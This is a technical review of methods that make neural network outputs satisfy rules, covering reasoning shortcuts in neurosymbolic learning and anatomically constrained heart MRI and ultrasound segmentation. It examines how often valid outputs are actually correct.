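The method needs a function *g* that measures how badly an output breaks the rules and equals zero only for valid outputs. It first runs the network as usual. If the output *ŷ* is valid, the method leaves it alone. Otherwise, it changes a temporary copy of the network's weights to make that output less likely, then runs the network again. It repeats these steps until the output is valid or it reaches a limit on the number of attempts. The temporary weights *W<sub>λ</sub>* minimise

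$$\Psi(x, \hat{y}, W_\lambda)\, g(\hat{y}) + \alpha \lVert W - W_\lambda \rVert,$$

where Ψ is the network's score for the output and *W* is the original set of weights. The first term lowers the score of an invalid output. The second, with its weight α (a number here, not a rule), keeps the adjusted network close to the original, on the assumption that the original weights contain useful information about the answer. The next input starts again from *W*.

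The method does not always find a valid output. Lee and colleagues tested it on semantic role labelling, which marks who did what in a sentence. They required each marked phrase to match a phrase in the sentence's grammatical tree. In "it is really like this", "like this" is a phrase in the tree but "really like this" is not. The best network broke this rule in 9.8% of sentences, and the method made 42% of those outputs valid. On a second task, building the grammatical trees themselves, it fixed 70% to 94% of the invalid outputs, depending on the network and the search procedure.

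Making an output satisfy the rule also did not guarantee that it was right. Among the role-labelling outputs that originally broke the rule, exact matches with the reference rose from zero to 19.9%. Lee and colleagues applied the rule only where the tree was consistent with the reference labels, so all the exact matches must be among the 42% that became valid. Slightly fewer than half of the repaired outputs were therefore exactly right. This is a substantial improvement, since all of them were wrong before, but a user still could not trust an output just because it satisfied the rule.

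A toy translation task from the same paper separates rules that apply to all outputs from rules that depend on the input. The network had to replace each "az" in a sequence with "aaa" and each "bz" with "zb". It trained on sequences of up to 20 letters, and its test sequences had 21 to 24. Every test output consisted of properly formed "aaa" and "zb" blocks, but some had the wrong number of a's, which should have been three times the number in the input. The network had learned what outputs look like more reliably than how they relate to the input. Gradient-based inference corrected the count in 65% of the outputs where it was wrong.

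### An output layer that excludes invalid answers

A different output layer can guarantee validity. Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, multiply a learned probability for each output by a function that is 1 if the output is valid and 0 if it is not:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{q(y \mid x)\; c(x, y)}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} q(y \mid x)\; c(x, y).$$

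Here *q* is the learned distribution, *c* is the constraint function, and dividing by *Z* makes the remaining probabilities add up to 1. Every invalid output has probability zero, so the layer can never return an invalid output.

In the organ example, the layer would keep only the three valid answers and divide their probabilities by 0.572. The liver would get 0.88, the spleen 0.09 and the kidney 0.02. If the organ is a kidney, the most probable answer would still be the liver, with a higher probability than before. The rule excludes contradictory answers but adds no evidence about which organ the scan shows.

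Unlike a filter on finished outputs, this layer is in place while the network trains. Training raises the probability of the right answer relative to the other valid answers, and doesn't have to lower the probability of invalid ones. The learned distribution *q* can also represent dependencies between outputs, unlike the pixel-by-pixel networks described earlier. As before, computing *Z* requires circuits.

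### How often valid answers are right

Ahmed and colleagues tested the layer on three tasks. In the first, a network had to find the shortest path between two points on a 4-by-4 grid with a third of its connections missing. In the second, it received a person's ranking of six types of sushi and had to predict their ranking of four others. In the third, it received a terrain map from the computer game *Warcraft II* and had to find the easiest route between opposite corners, with some terrain harder to cross.

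The table gives the percentage of outputs that satisfied the rules and the percentage that exactly matched the right answer. The last column is the second percentage divided by the first, which shows how often a valid output was right.

| Task and method | Valid | Exactly right | Right if valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paths: plain network | 7.0% | 5.6% | 80% |
| Paths: semantic loss | 75.2% | 28.5% | 38% |
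| Paths: semantic loss with uncertainty penalty | 91.6% | 30.1% | 33% |
| Paths: constrained layer | 100% | 37.6% | 38% |
| Rankings: plain network | 2.7% | 1.0% | 37% |
| Rankings: semantic loss | 69.8% | 15.0% | 21% |
| Rankings: semantic loss with uncertainty penalty | 96.0% | 18.2% | 19% |
| Rankings: constrained layer | 100% | 20.8% | 21% |
| *Warcraft*: plain network | 56.9% | 55.0% | 97% |
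| *Warcraft*: semantic loss | 61.2% | 59.4% | 97% |
| *Warcraft*: constrained layer | 100% | 78.2% | 78% |

Constraints helped a great deal. On the path puzzle, the constrained model was right almost seven times as often as the plain network. On the rankings, picking one of the 24 possible orders at random would be right 4.2% of the time. The plain network did worse than that, while the constrained model was right five times as often as random guessing. Some of the improvement came from the new layer's ability to represent dependencies that the plain network cannot.

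But although every output of the constrained model was valid, most were still wrong on the first two puzzles. Passing the rules also became weaker evidence of a right answer when more outputs passed, as the earlier calculation of *p*/*q* would suggest. On the *Warcraft* maps, a valid path from the plain network was right 97% of the time, compared with 78% for the constrained model. The constrained model found more right answers overall, but its users could no longer spot errors by looking for invalid outputs.

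The puzzles also differ in whether a better rule could fully determine the answer. The path rule already uses the input, since the path must follow connections that exist in the given grid. Adding the condition that no shorter path exists would fully determine the answer, and a standard algorithm could then find it without a neural network. In the sushi task, a rule can require four distinct places in the ranking, but no rule can determine which sushi a person likes.

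In *Warcraft*, the model's inexact routes were often nearly as efficient as the best one, even when they crossed quite different parts of the map. A valid but inexact answer may be good enough for someone who only wants an efficient route, but not for someone who needs to know which route another person took. Segmenting a patient's heart is closer to the second case, because a segmentation is meant to describe something that already exists.

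The constrained model also labelled slightly fewer individual connections correctly, at 96.3% compared with 97.7% for the plain network. A broken path can share more connections with the right answer than an unbroken path that takes another route. Similarly, in segmentation, a mask with a small hole can have a higher Dice score, which measures overlap with the expert's mask, than an intact one.

To keep the calculation manageable, Ahmed and colleagues restricted the *Warcraft* rule to paths shorter than 29 steps, a limit they took from the training data. A hard constraint is safe only if every correct answer satisfies it. If the correct route on a new map had 29 or more steps, the layer would give it zero probability.

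Ahmed and colleagues also compared two methods on 12 classification tasks in which labels form a hierarchy, so that anything labelled "cat" must also be labelled "animal". Both methods satisfied the hierarchy every time, but the share of exactly right answers ranged from under 2% on one genetics dataset to 86% on a set of medical images.

### When constraints leave only one answer

If the right answer is the only one that satisfies a set of constraints, then any output that satisfies them is right. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) studies when this happens in neurosymbolic systems, which combine a neural network with logical rules. The network recognises concepts in its input, such as the digits in two images, and the rules derive a label from those concepts, such as the sum of the digits. Training often supplies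 only the label, so the network has to learn to recognise the concepts without being given the correct ones.

In their first example, a network has four outputs, *n*<sub>0</sub> to *n*<sub>3</sub>, and each should stand for a different digit from 0 to 3. The intended assignment is (0, 1, 2, 3), which means that *n*<sub>0</sub> stands for 0, *n*<sub>1</sub> for 1, and so on. The constraints give only two sums:

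$$n_0 + n_3 = 3, \qquad n_1 + n_2 = 3.$$

Two pairs of different digits add up to 3, namely 0 with 3 and 1 with 2. Either pair can go to *n*<sub>0</sub> and *n*<sub>3</sub>, which leaves the other pair for *n*<sub>1</sub> and *n*<sub>2</sub>. Each pair can then go in either order, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 valid assignments:

- (0, 1, 2, 3), (0, 2, 1, 3), (3, 1, 2, 0) and (3, 2, 1, 0)
- (1, 0, 3, 2), (1, 3, 0, 2), (2, 0, 3, 1) and (2, 3, 0, 1)

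Only the first is intended. A network that learned any of the others would misread digits but still get both sums right every time.

If we also know that *n*<sub>1</sub> is 1, the second sum makes *n*<sub>2</sub> equal to 2, so *n*<sub>0</sub> and *n*<sub>3</sub> must be 0 and 3, in either order. Two assignments remain, (0, 1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2, 0). If digits could repeat, *n*<sub>0</sub> could be any of the four digits and *n*<sub>3</sub> would be 3 minus that digit, which leaves four assignments, including (1, 1, 2, 2). Takemura and colleagues mistakenly say in their introduction that the added fact reduces the eight one-to-one assignments to four, but the worked example in their appendix correctly gives two.

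Adding a second fact, that *n*<sub>0</sub> is 0, leaves only the intended assignment. Two labelled digits are the minimum here, because a single label has four possible values and cannot distinguish eight candidates.

### Right labels from wrong concepts

*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) calls the unintended solutions *reasoning shortcuts*. A model has learned a shortcut if it fits the training labels as well as any model could, but its concepts do not match the real ones. More training on the same objective does not correct the concepts, because the model has already met that objective.

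One example is a self-driving car with the rule that it must stop for a red light or a pedestrian. A model that mistakes pedestrians for red lights will still stop whenever it should, so the error is harmless. But if engineers reuse the model's concepts in an ambulance, which may ignore red lights in an emergency, the same error becomes dangerous because the ambulance would not stop for a pedestrian.

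Collecting every possible example does not always remove the ambiguity. Marconato, Teso and Passerini (2023), in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, consider three bits labelled by whether the number of 1s is odd or even. Four of the eight combinations are odd and four are even. A model can read each combination as any of the four with the same label and still get every label right, so there are 4<sup>4</sup> × 4<sup>4</sup> = 65,536 ways to read the eight combinations that give correct labels, only one of which is intended.

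One remedy is to require the model to reconstruct its input from the concepts, which prevents it from mapping two different combinations to the same one. This leaves 4! × 4! = 576 possible mappings. Another remedy is to label the bits themselves for some of the examples. With both remedies, labels for six of the eight combinations (three odd and three even) are enough to determine the rest, but without the reconstruction requirement all eight need labels.

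Restricting the network's structure can work better. Marconato and colleagues trained three types of neurosymbolic system on the three-bit task, and all 30 successful models of each type learned a shortcut. When they required the models to predict each concept only from its own part of the input, none did. If one function reads all three bits in turn, it can only copy the bits, flip them all or give them all the same value. Flipping all three changes whether the number of 1s is odd or even, and giving them all the same value always produces the same label, so only copying gives the right labels.

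This restriction was not enough when the training data were selective. In another task, Marconato and colleagues trained models to add two handwritten digits using only 16 of the 100 possible pairs, with both digits even or both odd. A model trained with the semantic loss had F1 scores, which account for both missed and false identifications, of 99.3 out of 100 on the sums and 0.2 on the digits. Different pairs of digits can have the same sum, so the model could get the sums right while misidentifying almost every digit.

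A second rule can remove much of this freedom. On a different set of digit pairs, models that learned only sums had digit scores of about zero, and models that learned only products scored between 38 and 78. Models that had to get both right scored at least 98. However, the researchers knew the true digits and could choose a second task that distinguished them.

Marconato and colleagues found the same problem in real driving scenes. They used DeepProbLog, a system whose predictions always comply with the given rules, to choose driving actions from 21 concepts, such as whether the road was clear. It scored 71.4 on actions but only 39.4 on concepts. Training it with concept labels raised the concept score to 60.5, but the action score fell to 68.2. Checking compliance with the rules could not have shown that the model based many of its actions on wrong concepts.

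*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025), an introduction to the subject, attributes wrong concepts to missing information, because in many tasks the labels and rules do not determine the concepts. A network can also get concepts wrong by failing to learn something the data do determine.

### Symmetry and the swap test

Many shortcuts exist because the constraints are symmetrical. In the four-digit example, no constraint involves 1 or 2 separately, and the two add up to 3, so swapping them turns any valid assignment into another valid one.

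Rules about anatomy can have symmetries too. Painchaud and colleagues' rules still hold if the heart is moved across the image, and a rule that requires one liver and one spleen still holds if their labels are swapped. Removing a symmetry requires a rule that treats the two cases differently. For example, a rule could require the liver to be on the right, but it would be wrong for patients with situs inversus.

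A simple test for ambiguity is to swap two concepts in a valid assignment and check whether the result is still valid. If any swap gives a valid result, there are at least two valid assignments. Takemura and colleagues prove that if the constraints allow only a single one-to-one assignment, every swap breaks a constraint.

Passing the swap test does not prove that the answer is unique. Their counterexample has three outputs that should stand for 0, 1 and 2. Each output must be one more than the output before it, counting in a circle so that 0 follows 2. The valid assignments are (0, 1, 2), (1, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 1). Swapping 0 and 1 in the first gives (1, 0, 2), which breaks the rule because 0 does not follow 1. Every other swap also breaks the rule. But moving all three digits one step around the circle gives another valid assignment, which the test misses because it only covers swaps.

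Testing for every possible symmetry would catch this example, but two valid assignments can exist even when no symmetry of the whole set of constraints maps one to the other. Constraints that link all the outputs together, as in the circular example, don't guarantee a unique answer either. Takemura and colleagues leave open the problem of finding a general condition that does.

### The cost of checking, and what the check assumes

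Without such a condition, a program has to search for alternatives. Takemura and colleagues' program takes the constraints and the intended assignment, confirms that the assignment satisfies the constraints, and then looks for another that does. Finding one proves that the constraints are ambiguous, and a computer can check this quickly. The program may have to exclude a vast number of possibilities to prove that no alternative exists.

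They prove three results about how hard this is:

- Deciding whether the intended assignment is the only valid one is coNP-complete. This makes it as hard as proving that a logical formula has no solution, for which nobody knows a method that is fast in every case.
- Counting the alternatives is #P-complete, which makes it as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula.
- Finding the smallest set of extra facts that removes every alternative, from a given list of candidates, is NP-hard. Each candidate fixes the meaning of some outputs, and choosing the fewest candidates that cover all the outputs is a well-known hard problem called set cover.

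These results describe worst cases, and many checks are easy in practice. The program took about half a second on benchmarks with 21 outputs, although it stopped counting at 10,000 alternatives.

The constraints determined a unique one-to-one assignment in only two of eight benchmarks. Two driving benchmarks had at least 10,000 alternatives. For tasks without handwritten digits, Takemura and colleagues built the constraints from only two to eight artificial examples, so a full training set might leave fewer alternatives.

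The check also requires someone to know the intended answer already. Without that answer, a program could still search for two different valid assignments. But if it found only one, the result would not show whether that assignment was right or a mistaken constraint had excluded the right one. Takemura and colleagues' repair program also needs the intended answer. It picks an output on which an alternative assignment differs from the intended one, then adds the intended meaning of that output as a new constraint.

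Anyone who looks at a handwritten digit can tell its intended meaning. The equivalent for segmenting a new patient's scan would be the correct labels of some of the pixels, and a program with enough of those labels would no longer need the rules. Some of the benchmark repairs came close to this. The program added 21 facts on a driving benchmark with 21 outputs and eight on a benchmark of coloured shapes with eight outputs, one for each output. In both cases it removed the ambiguity by writing out the whole answer, though its method does not look for the shortest repair. The digit benchmarks needed only one or two added facts.

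### Rules that a model satisfies by avoiding them

A model can satisfy a rule of the form "if P, then Q" by never predicting P, without learning anything about Q. This is the vacuous pass described earlier, but here training rewards it.

In *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, Takemura and Inoue (2026) demonstrate this with handwritten digits. They removed the labels from every 6 in the training data and instead gave the models the rule that an image is a 6 if it looks like a 9 when rotated by half a turn. A person who knew the other digits could learn to recognise a 6 from this rule.

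The model trained with the semantic loss never labelled a rotated 6 as a 9, so it never broke the rule, but it also recognised none of the 6s. DeepProbLog and NeurASP, another neurosymbolic system, recognised none either, and they labelled a rotated 6 as a 9 in only 6% and 1% of cases respectively. A rotated 6 looks like a 9, so these low rates were a sign that something had gone wrong.

Takemura and Inoue's own method recognised 92.3% of the 6s. It represents each logical statement as a separate entry in a matrix, so when a rule fails, training can correct the predictions responsible. They argue that this makes the network give a definite answer, whereas the semantic loss lets it spread probability over every digit except 9. Their results only partly support this explanation. NeurASP also ties its predictions to separate statements but failed completely, while DeepStochLog, which works differently,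 recognised 97.7% of the 6s. Takemura and Inoue conclude that separate statements are not enough without a suitable training method.

The improvement also varied with the task. With the labels of the 9s hidden instead and the rule reversed, the method recognised 65.6% of the 9s. On a second collection of handwritten digits, it recognised 42.4% of the 6s and 19.4% of the 9s. A model that had learned the concept from the rule should perform about as well when the rule is reversed or the handwriting changes.

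Takemura and Inoue's final experiment tests whether more constraints lead to better concepts. It starts with four sums, 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. The models are given images of the digits on the left and only the total on the right. A model could read the 2, 3 and 4 correctly, but it could also read them as 3, 2 and 3, or as 4, 1 and 2, and still get the right totals. Takemura and Inoue then add more sums, starting with 0 + 2 = 2. The table shows the percentage of digits that each method recognised.

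| Sums given | Matrix method | NeurASP | Semantic loss | DeepProbLog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four | 41.1% | 41.1% | 19.1% | 0.2% |
| Five | 68.3% | 97.4% | 19.1% | 0.2% |
| Seven | 99.5% | 99.3% | 27.1% | 0.2% |

The fifth sum is enough to determine every digit. The first two sums identify 0 and 1, the fifth identifies 2, and the totals of 5 and 6 then identify 3 and 4. But adding the fifth sum did not improve two of the methods, and the matrix method needed seven sums to get nearly everything right. So training can fail to find the solution even when the constraints allow only one.

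How the researchers wrote the rules also mattered. With five sums, NeurASP reached 97.4% when the program listed the permitted digit pairs for each total, but only 41.1% when the program expressed the same rules arithmetically.

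## Heart segmentation guaranteed to satisfy sixteen anatomical rules

In 2017, research teams competed to segment heart MRI scans in the Automated Cardiac Diagnosis Challenge (ACDC). Even the most accurate programs drew some hearts with holes, extra pieces or other impossible features. In *Cardiac MRI Segmentation with Strong Anatomical Guarantees*, Painchaud, Skandarani and colleagues (2019) proposed a way to repair these errors in the output of any segmentation program. Painchaud and colleagues extended the method to ultrasound in 2020.

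### The rules

The sixteen rules apply to one short-axis slice at a time.

| What the rules forbid | Where they apply | Number of rules |
|---|---|---|
| A hole inside a structure | Left ventricle, right ventricle, muscle | 3 |
| A hole between two structures | Muscle and either ventricle | 2 |
| More than one piece | Left ventricle, right ventricle, muscle | 3 |
| Separation | Right ventricle from muscle | 1 |
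| Contact | Left ventricle with right ventricle or background | 2 |
| A sharp concavity | Left ventricle, right ventricle, muscle | 3 |
| An outline too far from round | Left ventricle, muscle | 2 |

The first eleven rules are yes-or-no checks, and the last five use the training-data cutoffs mentioned earlier. To measure roundness, Painchaud and colleagues divide a structure's area *A* by the area of a circle with the same perimeter *P*, which gives 4π*A*/*P*². A circle scores 1, a square 0.79, and a rectangle four times as long as it is wide 0.50.

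Ultrasound shows the heart lengthwise, so it needs a different list of rules. The twelve rules on this list also cover the left atrium, the chamber that feeds the left ventricle. Two of them concern the thickness of the muscle. One compares its thinnest part with its thickest, and the other compares its thickness with the width of the ventricle.

### Finding a nearby valid heart

When a mask fails a rule, the program looks for a similar mask that passes. There are far too many possible masks to search directly, so it searches among short codes produced by an autoencoder, a pair of networks trained together. The encoder compresses a mask into a code of 32 numbers, and the decoder turns the code back into a mask. The 2019 version learned from 1,902 masks drawn by experts. Since 32 numbers cannot record every pixel, the autoencoder has to learn the main ways heart shapes vary.

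The search only works if a code that lies between the codes of two valid hearts usually produces a valid heart. Painchaud and colleagues encouraged this in three ways. They used a variational autoencoder, which adds random variation to the codes during training so that similar codes produce similar masks. They centred each mask on the left ventricle and rotated it until the two ventricles lay side by side. They also trained a single artificial neuron to predict the slice's position along the heart from its code, which pushed the encoder to arrange its codes along straighter lines.

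To test the arrangement, they repeatedly picked two expert masks and decoded 25 points on the line between their codes. With an ordinary autoencoder, 65% of the resulting masks broke a rule. A variational autoencoder reduced this to 5.8%, and adding both the alignment and the extra neuron reduced it to 1.25%.

The experts' masks alone supply too few codes. Even if each of the 32 numbers could only be high or low, there would be 2<sup>32</sup>, or about 4.3 billion, combinations. The program therefore generates more codes by drawing them at random and keeping a code *z* only if

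$$u < \mathbb{1}(\text{dec}(z))\,\frac{P(z)}{M\,Q(z)}.$$

Here dec(*z*) is the decoded mask, and 𝟙 equals 1 if that mask passes every rule and 0 if it doesn't. *Q* is the bell-shaped distribution that supplies the random codes, *P* is an estimate of how common those codes are among expert masks, *M* is a scaling constant, and *u* is a random number between 0 and 1. The program therefore rejects every invalid heart and is more likely to accept codes that resemble those of expert masks. It continues until it has accepted four million codes.

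To repair a mask, the program encodes it as *z* and finds the closest of the four million codes, *z*′. Replacing *z* with *z*′ would guarantee a valid heart but might change the mask more than necessary, so the program tries points on the line between them:

$$z + \alpha\,(z' - z), \qquad 0 \leq \alpha \leq 1.$$

The program starts halfway, at α = 1/2. If the decoded mask passes, it tries a smaller move; if not, it tries a larger one. Each try halves the remaining interval. Suppose 1/2 passes, 1/4 fails, 3/8 passes, 5/16 fails and 11/32 passes. The program stops after these five tries and uses 11/32, the smallest move that passed. It then undoes the centring and rotation. The whole repair takes about a second per image.

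The result is a nearby valid heart, though not necessarily the nearest, because the program searches along only one line. "Nearby" refers to the distance between codes, and the search does not use the scan.

The guarantee comes from testing the decoded masks, because the autoencoder alone often fails to correct invalid ones. When Painchaud and colleagues passed invalid masks through it without the search, between 12 and 182 slices per segmentation method remained invalid. A version trained specifically to correct errors was ten times faster than the full search but still left between 6 and 137 invalid slices per method.

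### Every slice passes

The main test used 1,076 slices from the contest's 50 test patients. The slices had been segmented by ten methods from the contest and by ACNN, a network that learns typical heart shapes as well as pixel labels. The table shows five of these eleven methods, with scores before and after the repair. The last two columns give the average error in the ejection fraction, in percentage points.

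| Method | Invalid slices | Dice | Hausdorff distance (mm) | Error, left ventricle | Error, right ventricle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isensee | 128 → 0 | .926 → .923 | 9.1 → 9.2 | 2.16 → 2.20 | 4.85 → 4.82 |
| Khened | 55 → 0 | .915 → .912 | 11.3 → 10.9 | 2.39 → 2.42 | 5.24 → 5.27 |
| Wolterink | 324 → 0 | .907 → .903 | 10.8 → 11.0 | 2.75 → 2.84 | 6.59 → 6.44 |
| ACNN | 139 → 0 | .892 → .889 | 12.3 → 13.1 | 2.46 → 2.50 | 3.68 → 3.71 |
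| Yang | 572 → 0 | .800 → .752 | 27.5 → 10.2 | 6.22 → 9.10 | 15.99 → 21.76 |

Before the repair, 5% to 53% of slices broke at least one rule, depending on the method. Afterwards, no slices from any of the eleven methods did.

The repair did not make the masks more accurate overall. Dice scores fell for all eleven methods, although ten of them lost only 0.002 to 0.005. The Hausdorff distance rose for seven methods and fell for four, and no rise exceeded 1.3 mm, less than the width of a pixel. Most of the loss in Dice seems to come from compressing the mask into 32 numbers, because the autoencoder gives almost the same scores without the search.

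Two simpler versions of the repair also removed every invalid slice. One replaced each invalid code with the nearest expert's code, and the other used the nearest of the four million. Although all three methods left no invalid slices, Wolterink's Dice score was .752 with the first simpler version, .887 with the second, and .903 with the full method.

If the masks are no more accurate, the guarantee must have some other benefit. Painchaud and colleagues argue that a clinician would rather have a system that produces plausible masks close to the expected ones than an efficient system that sometimes produces absurd ones. In their view, users can't trust a measurement taken from an absurd mask, even if the absurdity hardly changes it.

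This argument is reasonable, because a doctor who notices a hole of a few pixels may wonder what else the program got wrong, even though the hole barely affects the volume of the ventricle. The study did not test whether clinicians trusted the repaired masks more, or whether that trust would have been justified. If holes tend to accompany larger errors, the doctor's suspicion is useful, and the repair removes the hole that would have prompted it.

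### The weakest method

The repair had the largest effect on Yang's method, which had broken a rule in more than half of the slices. Its Hausdorff distance fell from 27.5 to 10.2 mm, close to that of the best methods. But its Dice score fell from .800 to .752, and its ejection-fraction errors grew by about three points for the left ventricle and six for the right.

These changes can occur together. One stray patch far from the heart can determine the Hausdorff distance, and replacing the mask with one compact heart removes the patch. But the program chooses the new heart for its similarity to a bad mask, so it may well have the wrong size or position, which would lower the Dice score and distort the ejection fraction. This explanation is likely, but the published averages aren't enough to confirm it.

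Painchaud and colleagues write that the repair "does not worsen their overall scores" even for inaccurate methods, such as those of Grinias and Yang. This is roughly true for Grinias, whose Dice score went from .835 to .833 and whose left-ventricular error fell slightly. For Yang, it is true only of the Hausdorff distance. The average error in the right ventricle's ejection fraction rose from 16 points to 22, and an estimate with either error would be of little use to a doctor. The program does not change valid masks, so the whole decline comes from the slices it repaired.

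The ultrasound results show a milder version of the same pattern. U-Net, a standard segmentation network, produced 84 invalid masks on 2,000 images, and the repair reduced that number to zero. Its Dice score rose from .921 to .923, but its ejection-fraction error also rose, from 5.4 to 5.7 points. For SRF, an older method without a neural network, the Dice score stayed at .879 and the ejection-fraction error rose from 12.7 to 14.3 points.

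### Valid but inaccurate

Painchaud and colleagues write that their method "by no means guarantees that the produced output is close to the groundtruth", which is the expert's mask. They illustrate this with an MRI scan and an ultrasound scan, both captioned "valid but inaccurate".

In a third example, the error came instead from how the program rotates masks. Before encoding an ultrasound mask, the program rotates it so that the long axis of the left ventricle is vertical, and it reverses the rotation after the repair. SRF's original mask was so distorted that its long axis was horizontal, so reversing the rotation left the repaired heart well formed but perpendicular to the real one.

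The sideways heart then failed the rule that compares the ventricle's width with the thickness of the muscle. The program measures both across the middle of the structure's bounding box, assuming the heart is upright. When the heart lies on its side, these measurements are not the true width and thickness. This explains why SRF still had two invalid masks after the full repair, the only failures among the seven ultrasound methods.

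The rule wrongly flagged the heart's proportions, which were normal. The mask was badly wrong, though, because the heart was sideways, and no other rule rejected it. Measuring along the ventricle's own axis would correct the rule, but the sideways heart would then pass. A separate rule about orientation could reject it.

### One slice at a time

The short-axis rules also apply to each slice separately, so they don't limit how much the shape can change from one slice to the next. Suppose the left ventricle is 5 cm wide in one slice, 2 cm in the next and 5 cm in the one after. Each slice could satisfy all sixteen rules, even though together they form a ventricle with a deep groove around it.

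Networks make the most mistakes at the ends of the heart. Mariscal-Harana, Kifle and colleagues (2021) trained nnU-Net on scans from two British hospitals and tested it on 456 other scans from the same hospitals (*Improved AI-based Segmentation of Apical and Basal Slices from Clinical Cine CMR*). The table gives the average Dice scores.

| Structure | Base | Middle | Apex (tip) |
|---|---|---|---|
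| Left ventricle | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Muscle | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Right ventricle | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.73 |

Ammann (2023) likewise found that errors accumulated at the base and apex for every network tested, despite good overall agreement with the expert.

A mistake at the base can have an effect out of proportion to the number of slices there. The base moves towards the apex as the heart contracts, so the top slice may show the ventricle when it is full but not when it is empty. Mariscal-Harana and colleagues note that slices at the base therefore contribute heavily to estimates of how much blood the ventricle pumps out. The muscle at the base also doesn't completely enclose the ventricle, so the rules for a closed ring are least suitable there, even though that is where extra checks would be most useful.

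A new rule could limit how much the masks in neighbouring slices may differ. But *Local2Mesh* (2026), which describes a method for building a three-dimensional ventricle from slices, notes that the slices can be misaligned because patients hold their breath separately for different ones. Correct masks may therefore shift suddenly from one slice to the next, and the rule's cutoff would need to be loose enough to allow this.

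### Two valid masks and a wrong ejection fraction

The rules also treat the full and empty heart separately, although the ejection fraction depends on both. Take a left ventricle that spans eight slices spaced 10 mm apart, and treat it as a cylinder to keep the arithmetic simple. Its radius is 25 mm when full and 20 mm when empty. The volumes are

$$V_{\text{full}} = 8 \times 1 \times \pi \times 2.5^2 = 157\ \text{mL}, \qquad V_{\text{empty}} = 8 \times 1 \times \pi \times 2.0^2 = 101\ \text{mL},$$

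with lengths in centimetres. The ejection fraction is therefore 1 − (20/25)², or 36%.

Suppose the network segments the full ventricle perfectly but draws the empty one with a radius 1.5 mm, or about one pixel, too small. The radius is then 18.5 mm and the ejection fraction is 1 − (18.5/25)², or 45%. This moves the patient above the 40% threshold that doctors use, so a weak heart could look healthier than it is.

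Both masks can pass all sixteen rules, because the ventricle is a single round disc in every slice and the muscle fits closely around it. The Dice score would do little to reveal the error, because the empty ventricle would score 0.92 against the true one, above the 0.90 that Painchaud and colleagues give for agreement between experts.

Other errors that the rules allow have quite different effects:

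| Error in the masks | Full (mL) | Empty (mL) | Ejection fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 157 | 101 | 36% |
| Empty outline 1.5 mm too small | 157 | 86 | 45% |
| One slice left blank when empty | 157 | 88 | 44% |
| Both radii 20% too small | 101 | 64 | 36% |
| Full and empty masks swapped | 101 | 157 | −56% |

The blank slice passes because it contains nothing for the rules to test. When both radii are 20% too small, each volume is 36% too low, but the errors cancel in the ejection fraction. Swapping the masks gives a negative ejection fraction, which is impossible, even though each mask is valid by itself.

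A rule requiring the ventricle to be smaller when empty would catch the swap. It would miss the first two errors, because 45% and 44% are ordinary values that other patients have. An error of nine points is unusual for a good network, and Isensee's method was wrong by an average of 2.2 points for the left ventricle. This example therefore shows what the rules permit but doesn't measure how often such errors happen.

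### Rules for the whole heartbeat

Some of the same researchers soon wrote rules that compare images over time. Painchaud, Duchateau and colleagues (2021), in *Echocardiography Segmentation with Enforced Temporal Consistency*, studied ultrasound videos, in which the outline of the heart should change smoothly from frame to frame. They tracked seven measurements:

- the area, length, orientation and width at the valves of the left ventricle
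- the area of the muscle
- the horizontal and vertical position of the heart's centre

They first rescaled each measurement by its range. If *s<sub>t</sub>* is its value in frame *t*, the program flags that frame when

$$|s_{t+1} + s_{t-1} - 2s_t| > \tau,$$

where τ is a cutoff for that measurement. For example, a ventricle whose rescaled area goes from 0.60 to 0.55 to 0.50 is shrinking steadily, and the left side equals zero. If the middle value were 0.65 instead, the left side would be 0.20. The researchers took initial cutoffs from the training data and then raised them by hand until every flagged frame they inspected was a real inconsistency.

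They tested five networks on 98 videos with 4,531 frames. Four of the networks produced at least one inconsistent frame in every video. The fifth, designed to use information from several frames, did so in 68 videos. Yet no network broke the older anatomical rules in more than 12 frames. U-Net broke them in only one frame, although all 98 of its videos were inconsistent over time. Standard clean-up steps, such as filling holes and removing stray patches, had removed some anatomical errors before this count.

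Passing each frame through an autoencoder did not help, and the same four networks were still inconsistent in all 98 videos. Painchaud, Duchateau and colleagues therefore encoded every frame and smoothed the codes over time just enough to satisfy the new rules. Afterwards, four of the five networks had no inconsistent videos and the fifth had one. No frame broke an anatomical rule, and the Hausdorff distance improved by about 0.5 mm on average.

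However, the ejection-fraction error rose for four of the five networks, from 2.7 to 3.8 points in U-Net's case. The researchers explain that smoothing flattens peaks, while the ejection fraction depends on the largest and smallest volumes. They consider the change acceptable because repeated ultrasound measurements can vary by about three points, and because doctors need other measurements, such as how fast the muscle moves, which require consistent masks throughout the beat. These are good reasons to want smooth masks, but someone who needs only the ejection fraction would be better off with U-Net's original output. Smoothing can also erase a real movement if it is fast enough, as it did in one patient whose heart wall moved abruptly near the apex.

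Ling, Painchaud and colleagues (2023) reported in *Extraction of volumetric indices from echocardiography* that clinicians still considered such networks unreliable, partly because their outputs were inconsistent over time. The new rules addressed this inconsistency.

### Training on the rules

Judge, Judge and colleagues (2024) later used the rules as a training signal in *Domain Adaptation of Echocardiography Segmentation Via Reinforcement Learning*. They wanted a network trained on one collection of ultrasound images to work on 10,000 unlabelled images from other scanners and hospitals.

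The network first segments some of the new images, and a program tests the masks against ten anatomical rules. The nearest-heart method repairs the invalid masks, and the pixels it changes are treated as errors. The program also makes damaged copies of valid masks. A second network learns from these pairs to predict which pixels are wrong, given an image and its mask. Its predictions become the reward for training the segmentation network.

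On 220 test patients, 98.9% of the resulting masks were valid, compared with 91.5% for the original network and 95.0% for nnU-Net. The average Dice score also rose, from 91.8 out of 100 for the original network to 93.3. Training on the rules can therefore improve accuracy when a network is applied to unfamiliar images.

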